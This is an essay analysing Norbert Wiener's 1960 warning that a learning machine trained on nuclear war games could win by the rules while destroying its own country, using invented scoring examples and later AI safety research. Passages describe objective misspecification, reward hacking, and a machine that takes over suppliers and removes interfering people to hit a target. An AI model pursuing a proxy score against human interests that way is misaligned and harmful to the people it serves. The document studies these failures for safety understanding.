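# Wiener's war-gaming machine and the "nominal victory on points"

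## What Wiener wrote and the machine he had in mind

In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener described a machine that a government might one day use to decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. Its builders could not train it on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games, the simulated conflicts with fixed rules that armed forces use to teach officers and test plans. Every war game needs a criterion of victory, a rule that settles who has won, sometimes by counting points. The machine would get better at winning by that rule. If the rule left out something the country cared about, Wiener warned, the machine might well arrive at a way of fighting that won the game and destroyed the country. He called this outcome a "nominal victory on points". Writers on artificial intelligence now call the underlying fault a misspecified objective, meaning a goal that omits or wrongly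 weighs something the machine's makers care about.

Wiener (1894–1964) entered college at 11, took a Harvard doctorate at 18 and joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1919. During the Second World War he worked on the mathematics of anti-aircraft fire, where the gunner must aim where the aeroplane will be when the shell arrives. Afterwards he openly refused further military work. Most of his colleagues thought this eccentric at best, according to his biographer Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to a reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Wiener is best known as the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system acts, compares the result with its aim, and corrects its next action.

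The warning appeared in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which *Science* published on 6 May 1960. Wiener had adapted the article from a lecture he gave on 27 December 1959 at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He argued mainly against the comfortable belief that nothing can come out of a machine that somebody has not put in, and that machines must therefore stay under their makers' control. His counterexample was a machine that played checkers (draughts) and had surprised its maker, and he based most of what he said about nuclear war on how it worked.

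### The checkers machine

Wiener's fullest description is in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion. At each turn the rules leave the machine a certain number of legal moves. It gives each of them a number, the figure of merit, and plays the move with the highest. The number combines several things that experienced players look for, such as how many squares a side commands, how freely its pieces can move, and how many pieces it has. In the simplest case the machine multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

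figure of merit = (a × command) + (b × mobility) + (c × pieces)

The weights a, b and c are initially guesses. A machine that never changes them always gives the same reply to the same position, so an opponent who finds a trick that works can keep using it. Wiener compared the situation to correspondence chess, in which two people play by post and learn each other's character from the moves alone. The fixed machine would seem very rigid to its opponent.

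The machine learns by pausing play from time to time to review its record of finished games. During the review it scores the weights instead of the moves, and adjusts them to favour whatever was associated with winning. In Wiener's example, the weights for command, mobility and number of pieces change from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2. A change of that size can alter which move the machine chooses. Suppose one move is worth 3 units of command, 1 of mobility and 1 of pieces, and another is worth 1, 4 and 3. Under the old weights the first scores 35 and the second 37. Under the new ones the first still scores 35 but the second drops to 28, so the machine now chooses the first.

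In 1961, in the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener stated the task more exactly. A won game counts as 1, a lost game as 0 and a drawn game as perhaps a half, and the aim is to find the combination of features that best reproduces those numbers. Learning can move the weights, and with them the whole style of play, far from anything the programmer wrote down, but it cannot change the scores, which come from the rules of the game. No step in the procedure checks whether they are the right things to count. This follows from Wiener's definition of learning, in which a system adjusts its own way of responding to do better by some criterion of merit that comes from outside the system.

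The real case was a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that he had given it only the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features, some of them redundant and others missing. The program had to find out for itself how much each feature should count, and even whether it should count for a move or against it. After 8 or 10 hours of machine play it could play a better game than Samuel. (Wiener gave the figure as 10 to 20 hours in 1960 and 1961, and as a day or so in 1964.)

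Samuel tried two procedures. In one, the program stored positions it met often, which saved time and let it look further ahead when they came up again. In the other, it adjusted its weights by playing against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed. Wiener's machine, which pauses to analyze an archive of old games, is therefore a somewhat simplified version of Samuel's.

The victory was also modest. Samuel was no checkers expert by his own account, and Wiener acknowledged in *God and Golem, Inc.* that Samuel could beat the program again after a little instruction and practice. Wiener had also noted in *Science* that the program played the endgame poorly because it applied the same strategy to a nearly empty board as to a full one. Even a much stronger version could not outplay checkers masters, as Samuel reported in a later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers.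 II*. I don't think these limits undermine Wiener's use of the example.

Wiener needed one example of a program that had come to play in ways its author had not foreseen and could not immediately counter, and Samuel's was one. But in 1960 it was still very far from a program that could handle nuclear strategy.

### Why perfect play was the wrong model

Wiener thought that game theory, the obvious theory for a machine that plays war games, described a different kind of player. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had set out the theory in 1944. In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener explained that it works backwards from the end of the game. On the last move, a player wins if possible and otherwise tries for a draw. On the move before, the opponent tries to prevent either result, and so on back to the opening, with each side always expecting the best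 possible reply. People can work out ticktacktoe completely this way, after which the game loses its interest, but nobody could do the same for checkers or chess. Wiener added that war has no complete theory either.

His second objection was that perfect play need not be the best policy against an imperfect opponent. Admiral Nelson knew that the continental navies had far less experience at sea than his own, and he took risks that would have been foolish against an equal. If he had assumed that they would use the best possible strategy, he would have ended up in a long and indecisive war. Napoleon likewise counted on the rigidity of the Austrian general Wurmser. Both commanders relied on what their opponents had done before, as does a machine that learns from past games.

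Wiener drew the contrast a little too sharply. His own design for a chess machine, in the 1948 edition of the same book, looked two or three moves ahead and valued each line of play much as in von Neumann's theory. Samuel's program also searched a tree of moves and replies. Neither could search to the end of the game, so both had to make a rough estimate of the value of the position where they stopped. That estimate was the part Samuel's program could improve by adjusting its weights.

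Even with this correction, a learning machine differs from a perfect player in the way that matters for the war game. Its policy depends on the games in its record as well as the rules, while a perfect player's policy follows from the rules alone. For nuclear war, that record could contain only simulations.

### The four versions of the example

Wiener discusses the war-gaming machine in two short paragraphs of his *Science* article. He thought it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would one day program the pushing of the button, and supposed that simpler automatic devices that did not learn were probably already in use. The learning machines would have to train on war games, as commanders and staff officers did. If the rules for victory did not match what "we actually wish for our country", the machine would more than likely find a policy that won on points "at the cost of every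 interest we have at heart", including national survival. Only this version mentions points or describes the victory as "nominal".

Wiener returned to the example a year later, in chapter IX of the second edition of *Cybernetics*. There he restated the warning as a requirement that the values of winning in the training games be the same values that people hold at heart about the outcome of a real war. He also addressed self-deception, writing that the machine will not follow people in the "prejudices and emotional compromises" by which they "call destruction by the name of victory". This is hard to interpret, because a machine whose rule counts ruin as a win does follow its makers in that sense. Wiener seems to have meant that people who talk of victory in such a war have unspoken reservations about it, which never become part of the machine's rule.

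The other two versions came out in 1964, though Wiener had signed the preface of *God and Golem, Inc.* in August 1963. In the book he wrote, without his earlier hedges, that a machine that plays a war game under some conventional interpretation of victory will pursue victory "at any cost, even that of the extermination of your own side", unless the definition of victory rules that out. He added that people have a motive for getting the definition wrong, because those who guess the least damage from a nuclear war can pass for patriots, and generals and missile companies would lose much of their purpose if such a war made no sense.

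Wiener's plainest wording is in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview dated 24 February 1964, about three weeks before his death. When the magazine asked about computers in military decisions, Wiener replied that soldiers learn their job by war games and have played them on maps for centuries. He said a computer could be set to do the same with a formal criterion for winning a war, but the criterion had better be what one really wants "and not a formalization of what you want". Otherwise, he warned, the computer may "win the war technically and destroy everything". He said he would instead build systems that work out what would happen if someone pushed the button under many different circumstances, and that indicate when not to push it.

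Wiener grew surer over these years that governments were considering such machines, but he offered no more evidence for it. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he said only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and Russia were toying with the idea. In the interview he had "no doubt" that people were looking at the question from the learning-machine point of view, and his reason was that such ideas were current. This is thin evidence about military practice in 1964, but his argument about the criterion of victory does not depend on it.

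### Forerunners, 1949 to 1954

The phrase "nominal victory on points" dates from 1960, but Wiener had most of the ideas behind it a decade earlier. In 1949 *The New York Times* invited him to write about the coming machine age. Markoff (2013), in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots*, reported that the Sunday editor asked for a rewrite and got one, that the paper then asked Wiener to resend the first draft, and that Wiener, who was travelling in Mexico, gave up on the essay. An independent scholar found it in December 2012 at MIT, whose libraries hold an eight-page version of *The Machine Age* (1949).

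In the long excerpts that Markoff published, Wiener already wrote that machines will do what people ask of them, not what people ought to ask, and illustrated the point with a horror story about three wishes. He also wrote that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". But he was writing about factories and the workers they would no longer need, and the excerpts contain no war game.

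Wiener brought war into the discussion in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In the revised text of 1954, which Heims describes as significantly different from the first edition, he wrote that chess-playing machines belonged to a class of machines with "some very sinister possibilities". He based this on a remark by Claude Shannon of the Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had described a chess-playing machine for general readers in *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950). By Wiener's account, Shannon had suggested that such a machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations and picks the best move at each stage. Wiener took this entirely seriously, and thought that people in Washington who had read von Neumann and Morgenstern did too.

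Wiener had not yet described a machine that wins the wrong game. A Dominican friar named Dubarle, reviewing *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948, had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing that would treat whole populations as players. Wiener answered that the real danger was the people who might use such machines to control everyone else. He also judged the time "not yet ripe" for designing a chess machine that learned.

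His account of what could go wrong with a decision-making machine was also different. In the 1954 text only a machine that cannot learn is "literal-minded", his word for an agency that grants exactly what someone asked for, whatever they meant. A machine that can learn has the opposite fault, because it need not decide as its owners would have. A chess machine that could learn might even turn without notice into a machine for doing something else, if the rules of chess were not built into it as fixed constraints.

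By 1961 Wiener had changed his mind. "The new and real agencies of the learning machine are also literal-minded," he wrote in *Cybernetics*. Samuel's program, which he discussed in the same chapter, was probably the reason. Its definition of winning stayed fixed while its way of winning changed from day to day. Wiener's war-gaming machine has both faults he had earlier kept apart. It acts only to raise its score, and its owners cannot predict how it will do so.

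## The gap between winning by the rules and what a country wants

Wiener's argument that a high score can mean ruin rests on three premises. The first is that the machine pursues only the criterion of victory its makers give it. The second is that this criterion omits or underweights some of what the country values. The third is that a strong player will give those things up whenever doing so earns points. For a program like Samuel's, the first premise is true by construction, because the program can tell good policies from bad ones only by its score. The other two are about war and could be false. For example, a criterion might omit the lives of the country's own people and do no harm, if the policies that scored best also happened to keep those people alive.

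### Why war needs a scoring convention

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener said that a game-playing machine can take over an activity only if there is an objective test of whether the machine has done well. Checkers meets this condition because its rules are "simple and inexorable," and even a child who has read them can tell whether a game is won or lost, however hard it may be to win. The croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland* does not meet it, because the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves, the mallets are flamingoes, and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules and sending the players to the headsman. Winning has no meaning in such a game, so no machine could learn to win it.

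Wiener thought that people could formalise war into a game with definite rules, but somebody has to make up those rules. The rules of checkers fully define what winning is, whereas a country fights for its safety or independence, and a count of destroyed targets is only a proxy for these. The machine cannot learn without some such count, so making learning possible also creates a gap between winning by the rules and getting what the country wants.

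Wiener saw the same difficulty in machine translation. A good translation gives its readers the impression the original gave its own readers, and he doubted that anyone could reduce this to formal rules. Instead, he suggested that one machine translate from English into Danish and an independent one translate the result back, so that an English speaker could check whether the two English texts matched. He called this test necessary "if not sufficient", and preferred to keep an expert translator to criticize the machine's work.

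### An invented war game

Wiener put no numbers on his war-gaming machine. Those that follow are invented, and serve only to show how the premises work together. Suppose a war game awards one point for each enemy target destroyed and deducts half a point for each of the player's own units lost:

score = targets destroyed − (½ × own units lost)

A policy of restraint destroys 10 targets, loses 4 units and leaves 99% of the country's population alive. With one point for each target destroyed and half a point deducted for each unit lost, it scores 10 − 2 = 8. An all-out attack destroys 90 targets, loses 80 units and leaves 5% of the population alive. It scores 90 − 40 = 50, so the machine chooses it.

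Learning makes this worse. A machine with badly chosen starting weights might play with restraint by accident, but reviewing its past games would shift those weights toward attacking, because the restrained games earned 8 points and the others 50. After enough practice it would attack reliably. More games would not help, because the score does not include the number of dead.

The danger therefore grows with the machine's skill. Wiener thought that an inadequate view of human purposes had done little harm in the past only because people lacked the technical means to act on it fully. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a similar result for machines scored on outcomes. Under its assumptions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from a machine competent enough to find the outcomes that a faulty objective ranks highest.

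Deducting points for lost units can protect people indirectly when heavy losses and mass deaths go together, as they do in these two policies. A deduction of more than 80/76 of a point per unit, or about 1.05, would make restraint score higher. But suppose the machine finds a way to hide its own forces, destroy 90 targets and lose only 5 units, while still leaving only 5% of the population alive. Even with a deduction of 1.1 points per unit, this policy scores 84.5 and restraint 5.6. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a measure which matched the real goal in past cases may fail once somebody maximises it, though not every such measure does.

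### Putting survival into the definition of victory

Wiener himself named the obvious fix, which is to include survival in the definition of victory. A rule requiring at least 10% of the population to survive would exclude the all-out attack, but it would allow a slightly smaller one that destroys 85 targets, loses 75 units and leaves exactly 10% alive. That attack scores 47.5, almost six times the score for restraint. A minimum like this gives the machine no reason to save more people than it requires.

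A higher minimum would exclude both attacks. The makers would then have to choose the figure and decide when to count survivors. If they count on the day the firing stops, people who starve the following winter are counted as alive.

The makers could instead award a bonus of w points for each percentage point of the population left alive. Restraint then scores 8 + 99w and the all-out attack 50 + 5w. Restraint wins only if

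8 + 99w > 50 + 5w, so 94w > 42, so w > 42/94, or about 0.45.

| Policy | No mention of survival | At least 10% must survive | Bonus of 0.4 | Bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint (99% alive) | 8 | 8 | 47.6 | **57.5** |
| All-out attack (5% alive) | **50** | excluded | **52** | 52.5 |
| Smaller attack (10% alive) | 47.5 | **47.5** | 51.5 | 52.5 |

The bold figure marks the machine's choice under each rule. With a bonus of 0.4, the rule includes survival and rewards every life saved, but it still leads to the country's destruction. Wiener's condition that the definition of victory must include survival is therefore too weak as he stated it, because the weight given to survival also matters.

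Even a bonus of 0.5 is right only for these three policies. It makes one enemy target worth two percent of the population. If the machine found a policy that destroyed 70 targets, lost 20 units and left 80% of the population alive, it would score that policy at 100 and restraint at 57.5, even though a fifth of the country would die. The makers have to choose a weight that gives acceptable answers for policies nobody has thought of yet.

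Marklund and colleagues argue that this problem is general. Designers can correct an objective after they see a particular failure, but they cannot list all the failures in advance. Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information a safe objective must contain about what its designers want. The minimum is very large when any given good outcome will probably be unattainable, because the objective must then also specify a great many alternatives.

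But the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives the machine no information about the value of another. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, but still treats the groups as unrelated. Neither version describes survival well, since anyone who knows that 5% survival is a disaster knows that 4% is too. The theorem is better evidence about the many other things a country values, which are harder to name and don't lie on one scale.

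Another repair replaces weights with strict priorities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving an instruction to shut down strict priority, so that no amount of success at other tasks can outweigh it. If the same rule were applied to the war game, the machine would compare policies by the number of survivors and use points only to break ties, so it would rank restraint above both attacks.

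But under this rule, a surrender that left 99.5% of the population alive would also rank above restraint, whatever happened to the country afterwards. Few governments want such a rule. Any government that keeps nuclear weapons to deter an attack already accepts some risk to its people for the sake of something else, and once it allows such trade-offs, it must again choose how much weight to give each goal.

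### "The Monkey's Paw" and other tales

Wiener explained the fault through a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. In "The Monkey's Paw", a sergeant-major back from India shows an English family a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The father takes it and wishes for £200. A man from the son's factory then tells the parents that their son has died in an accident there and that the company, without admitting responsibility, offers them £200. They wish for their son to come back. When they hear knocking in the dark, they realize what has come back and use the last wish to send it away.

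The paw is literal-minded in Wiener's sense, since the parents never said that they must not lose their son to get the money. Wiener expected people who program war games to make the same omission by asking for victory and forgetting to mention survival.

"The Monkey's Paw" is an imperfect analogy for the war game. A paw that took no account of the son's safety could have produced the £200 in many ways, most of which would have left him unharmed. Jacobs's paw does harm by design, because a holy man enchanted it to show the folly of defying fate. A war-gaming machine has no such purpose and does harm only when protecting lives conflicts with scoring points. The story takes that conflict for granted.

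Wiener's other examples are more like the machine, because the harm comes from getting too much of what somebody asked for. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he has forgotten how to stop it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy.

Wiener wrote in *Science* that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started should first make certain that they have given it the aim they truly want, rather than "a colorful imitation" of that aim. A count of destroyed targets is such an imitation because it resembles military success closely enough for people to mistake it for success.

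### When the omitted things go to extremes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell generalised the argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad. In the invented war game, n is 3 and k is 2. The rule counts targets and units but omits the population, which falls to 5%.

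Russell wrote that this "often" happens, and whether it does depends on conditions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out some of these conditions in a mathematical model. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. The machine's objective covers only some of these features, and resources are limited, so increasing one feature can require reducing another. If the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value.

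If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a feature that counts toward the score, so it would not yet have reached its best score.

That need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible value might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions to conclude that the person's losses have no limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. The harm may also take time to appear. In their example of a system that recommends content to users, the total benefit rises at first and falls later, whichever two of the four features the designers include. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in training large AI models, where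 high scores reflect real quality early on but stop doing so as optimisation continues.

In war, whether a machine would trade lives for points depends on whether the two compete. In a long conventional war, a country needs its workers to keep making shells and aircraft, so a machine that played for destroyed targets would score better by protecting those workers. In a nuclear exchange, both sides use weapons they have already built, so the population adds almost nothing more to the score, while a large attack invites retaliation that kills the population. This makes the premise about trading lives for points unusually plausible in Wiener's example.

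Russell's statement is also less obviously true of a machine with a moderate target. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers a machine that must keep widget production at 15. Random events will sometimes move production away from 15, and each deviation lowers the score. The machine can therefore score higher by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers and removing people who might interfere than by simply working efficiently and leaving the rest of the world alone. A war game that gave full marks for destroying ten or more targets would have a similar fault, since firing at ninety targets is more likely to destroy ten than firing at ten.

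### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Russell proposes that we stop giving machines a fixed objective. His 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, which quotes Wiener's sentence about purpose, sets out three principles: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it is uncertain at first what those values are, and it learns about them from the choices people make. He wrote that this uncertainty in a way "sidesteps Wiener's problem".

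A machine of this design treats a request only as evidence of what somebody wants, "not ground truth", as Russell told the Future of Life Institute. It would take the wish for £200 as a sign that the family needed money. It would also have learned, from everything else the parents did, that they wanted their son alive.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the formal version, called an assistance game. A person and a machine work towards the same objective, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible objective and revises these probabilities as it observes the person. Under suitable assumptions, it never expects to lose by letting the person switch it off. It also tends to leave alone any part of the world whose value it does not know.

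In the invented war game, uncertainty about the value of survivors could give the machine a reason to ask before acting. Suppose it thinks each percentage point of the population left alive is equally likely to be worth nothing or 0.6 of a point. The average, 0.3, is below the threshold of 0.45, so a machine that had to act at once would attack, with an expected score of 51.5 against 37.7 for restraint. If it could ask first, it would attack if the answer was "nothing", scoring 50, and hold back if the answer was "0.6", scoring 67.4. Asking would therefore raise its expected score by 7.2 points, to 58.7.

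The gain from asking depends on which possibilities the makers include. A machine that considered only 0 and 0.3 would attack whatever the answer was, so it would gain nothing by asking. The makers must still judge how much survival might matter, but a wide range is easier to get right than a single number.

It would be hard for a machine to learn from behaviour what a country wants in this case. Russell counts inaction as evidence, and decades without a nuclear war do suggest that governments value something above destroyed targets. But officers also play war games for points, and a machine that took their play at face value might conclude that they valued points. *AssistanceZero* (2025) showed that programs can solve complex assistance games. However, these programs need a model of how people will respond, and the models in earlier work can differ considerably from real behaviour.

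The machine's deference has limits too. Benavoli and colleagues proved that the machine always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person. If the person's rationality is limited, it stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its own uncertainty about what that person wants. A machine that had no uncertainty about its owners' wishes and rated them likely to blunder would have less reason to wait for them, and it might well rate commanders in a nuclear crisis that way.

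The country may also have no settled answer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which values people hold is different from being unsure whether any single scale can represent them. If independence and human lives have no common measure, there is no correct value of w for the machine to find. Benavoli and colleagues would let people decline to rank two options, instead of forcing a choice they might reverse next time. The machine could then treat restraint and attack as incomparable and leave the decision to its owners, if they had time to make it.

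## Learning from war games, and whether people could stop the machine

Even a perfect criterion of victory would not make the war-gaming machine safe. The machine must also predict the result of each action, and for a nuclear war it could get those predictions only from war games. Wiener thought such games were unreliable and that people would have little chance to correct the machine once a real war had begun.

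### No experience to learn from

Samuel's program learned checkers by playing under the same rules it would face in every later match, whereas a war game only resembles a war. Wiener gave two reasons in *Science* why a machine could not learn from real wars instead. Enough nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. And weapons were changing so fast that, by the time the machine had enough experience, the early wars would be little use in preparing for the next one.

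Wiener had noticed a milder form of the second problem in chess. A player who studies old games has to decide how far back to look, because new theory makes the older ones less useful. Simulated wars go out of date too, and somebody has to rewrite them whenever the weapons change.

Wiener doubted that the rewriting would keep up. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he wrote that war games had always been behind the times, and repeated the saying that good generals fight the last war and bad ones the war before that. "Always" is probably too strong. When wars were frequent, armies had officers who had fought under similar conditions and could tell when a game was wrong. Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so there are no experts in that kind of war. Wiener thought that hunger, disease and other indirect effects might do far more harm than the explosions and immediate fallout,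 and that people could only guess how large those effects would be.

He gave no evidence for his suspicion that patriotism and the interests of generals and missile companies would keep such guesses low, and there is some evidence against it. The U.S. Air Force funded the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, yet Jim Lipp calculated there that using the hydrogen bomb in Europe would kill nearly two million people in the best of circumstances. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history of RAND's early war games, the idea nearly made Lipp vomit, and he asked to leave the project. But if the people most troubled by such numbers tend to leave, the work passes to people who are less troubled, and estimates could drift downwards without anyone falsifying anything.

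### The right criterion with the wrong game model

Underestimating the damage and choosing a bad criterion of victory are different faults, and a machine can have either without the other. Wiener moved from people who underestimate the damage to people who forget to ask for survival without distinguishing them. Forgetting survival makes the criterion wrong, while underestimating the damage makes the game model wrong, that is, the war game's assumptions about what each action would cause in a real war.

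The invented war game shows the difference. Suppose its score now includes one extra point for each percentage point of the population left alive, and that this is exactly how much the country values survival. Restraint, which scored 8 before and leaves 99% alive, now scores 8 + 99 = 107. The all-out attack, which scored 50 before and leaves 5% alive, now scores 50 + 5 = 55, so a machine with an accurate model of the game chooses restraint.

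Suppose instead that the game model leaves out famine and disease, and predicts that 60% of the population would survive the attack. The attack now scores 50 + 60 = 110, so the machine chooses it. In the real war 5% survive, and the attack scores 50 + 5 = 55.

The machine has won only in the game. By the country's own criterion, the attack does much worse than restraint, so it is not even a nominal victory.

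A heavier weight on survival gives some protection. If each percentage point is worth w points, the machine makes the mistake only when

50 + 60w > 8 + 99w, so 42 > 39w, so w < 42/39, or about 1.08.

With a weight of 1.1, the machine would choose restraint despite the bad prediction. But no weight can correct for a bad enough model. If the model predicted that 99% would survive the attack, both policies would get the same bonus, and the attack would score 42 points higher at any weight.

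A more thorough search makes the problem worse. Suppose the machine compares a hundred versions of the all-out attack, each of which would really leave 5% alive. The game model predicts this correctly for 99 of them, which score 55 each. It wrongly predicts 60% survival for the last one, which therefore scores 110 and beats restraint. The machine chooses that attack, so one wrong prediction in a hundred is enough to lead to disaster.

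A wrong game model would also be harder to detect than a wrong criterion. If the criterion ignores survival but the game still records deaths, anyone who replays the winning policy will see that 95% of the population died. With a wrong game model, the replay shows 60% alive even if fewer would survive a real war, and only evidence from outside the game can correct the error. Weapons tests provided some of that evidence by measuring blast and fallout, but no test could measure what happens to a country's food supply after it loses most of its cities.

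### RAND's two Cold War Games

In the mid-1950s two divisions of RAND each designed a "Cold War Game" about the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. The mathematicians tried to express human behaviour as quantities they could analyse with game theory, while the social scientists gave their players a realistic situation and more freedom.

The mathematicians' game led to nuclear war several times, but the social scientists' game never did. In one of the mathematicians' sessions, the two superpowers opened with hydrogen bombs, after which a third player, representing a made-up Middle East, occupied both. W. P. Davison recalled that players in the social scientists' game felt a "crushing responsibility", and that those who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom usually became as cautious as the governments they had criticised.

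*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint to the realism of the game, which engaged the players' emotions. The comparison can't establish this, because the two games differed in many ways, and the mathematicians and social scientists may have started with different attitudes. But two groups in the same organisation modelled the same rivalry and got opposite results, so at least one of the games was a poor guide to that rivalry.

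The social scientists said that the mathematicians, who had hoped to remove judgement from the game, had only hidden it in their definitions of the variables. A learning machine would have the same trouble with any game model, because it cannot tell which of the numbers began as somebody's guess.

Learning from the social scientists' game would not have been safe either. Its players never launched, so its records contained no results of a launch, even simulated ones. A machine could copy the players' restraint from those records, but if it searched for a higher-scoring policy, it would need to estimate the results of launching from something else, most likely its designers' assumptions. It would also lack the feelings that seem to have held the players back.

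The mathematicians never found a useful way to quantify human behaviour, and their game failed. MIT and the State Department took up the social scientists' version. Even so, the mathematicians' general approach came to dominate American thinking about deterrence during the Cold War.

### Knowing when to turn it off

In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener argued that people could use an off switch to stop a machine's disastrous policy only if they knew that the danger point had come. He was answering a claim he had heard "again and again", that learning machines bring no new dangers because people can turn them off when they like. He wrote that having built the machine does not guarantee that people will know when it has become dangerous. Samuel, for example, lost to his own checkers program even though he had written every line of it.

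In *Science* Wiener had compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nervous system. The patient's muscles may be sound, but they send back no information about the position of the body, so the patient falls over. An operator with a working switch but no timely information is much like this patient. This also limits the assistance games that Russell proposes, since a machine that accepts being switched off is safer only if somebody knows when to switch it off.

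Speed makes the information harder to get. Wiener thought that people might understand what a machine had done only long after it had finished, just as a driver with good brakes can still hit a wall by reacting too late. After a launch, the switch would do little good because nobody can call back a ballistic missile. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported a similar warning by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler that military computers would react too fast for the people who nominally made the decisions. Burck thought their case one-sided and based on supposition, but added that military experts were already studying the problem.

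The chance to inspect the machine in peacetime is a good objection to the argument from speed, but only if the game model is right. The machine would do its learning before it was connected to any missiles, so its owners could examine its policy for months. They would have plenty of time to notice if the policy killed 95% of the population in the game. But inspections that rely on the game can't reveal errors in the game model itself. Those errors would come to light in a real war, when there would be too little time to examine the policy. Wiener made his points about war games and speed separately, and they are more convincing together.

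Wiener was almost as sceptical of "fail-safe" devices, then popular, which make a machine fail harmlessly, like a pump that empties itself instead of exploding. He considered them useful against a danger that people already understood and nearly useless against one they had not recognised. In the invented war game, engineers worried that the machine would ignore deaths could add a device that blocks any attack for which the game model predicts that less than half the population will survive. The device would block the all-out attack if the model predicted 5% survival. But if the model wrongly predicted 60%, an error the engineers had not anticipated, the device would let the attack through.

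### A machine that only advises

Wiener did not want governments to stop using computers in military planning. In U.S. News & World Report, he recommended systems that would forecast results and give warnings but would not choose a policy.

This is good advice about the criterion of victory, because a machine that chooses a policy has to reduce everything to one score, while a machine that reports outcomes can show the 90 destroyed targets next to the 5% left alive. An official would notice the 5% even if they had never thought to write survival into a rule.

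An advisory system helps less when the game model is wrong, since it would still report that 60% would survive. But it can run the game under several sets of assumptions. Suppose it predicts that 60% would survive the attack if the harvest held up and 5% if it did not. With one point for each percentage point alive, the attack beats restraint only if expected survival is above 57%, so the official would have to be about 95% sure of a good harvest to justify attacking. Having both predictions is much more useful than having one, but this works only if somebody has thought to ask about the harvest.

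Another advantage of advice not to push the button is that it can't start a war by mistake, but officials might take the absence of a warning as permission. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener described people's desire to shift responsibility for a terrible decision onto chance, their superiors, or a device that they cannot fully understand but presume to be objective. He compared this to the blank cartridges given to some members of a firing squad, and expected that whoever pushed the button in the next atomic war would ease their conscience in the same way. A person who approves whatever the machine recommends adds very little protection.

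### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He also defended the belief that Wiener had attacked, writing that "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in," except in the occasional malfunction (as quoted by Pessimists Archive). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer has specified. Samuel thought the only alternatives were to believe in magic or to regard the human will as an illusion.

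Samuel meant his account to be reassuring, but it describes the danger Wiener warned about rather well. Most of it is compatible with the war-gaming example, which does not require the machine to have a will. In the original version of the invented game, the machine attacks only because attacking scores more. In Samuel's terms, the programmer's intention is to score points and the all-out attack is a subsidiary intention. The rule that somebody put in led to killing 95% of the population without anyone asking for that result.

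The two men also meant different things by "put in". Wiener granted in 1964 that, in one sense, the designer builds in all of a machine's unexpected intelligence. But he denied that the designer must have foreseen all its habits, because then Samuel would have had no difficulty in beating his own program. According to Burck, Samuel explained his defeats by saying that the program used no information or technique that people could not know, and only did in seconds a detailed, unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This may show that the program was not cleverer than Samuel, but it supports Wiener on the question of control, because someone who needs years to check a decision can't correct it in time.

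Samuel's reply is stronger against other parts of Wiener's article. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to the Greek philosophers kept as slaves by less intelligent Romans. Such slaves, he wrote, must often have dominated their masters. He added that the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction of rule by machines was coming nearer. These remarks suggest that machines could have purposes of their own, and nothing about the checkers program supported that idea. Samuel accepted that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

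Wiener and Samuel largely agreed about responsibility. When the interviewer asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, Wiener answered "If we let them," and said that machines would not do so unless people created a setup for it. He said that if people ended up less intelligent than their machines, the result would be suicide, not assassination. Samuel drew a much calmer conclusion from the same idea, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man.

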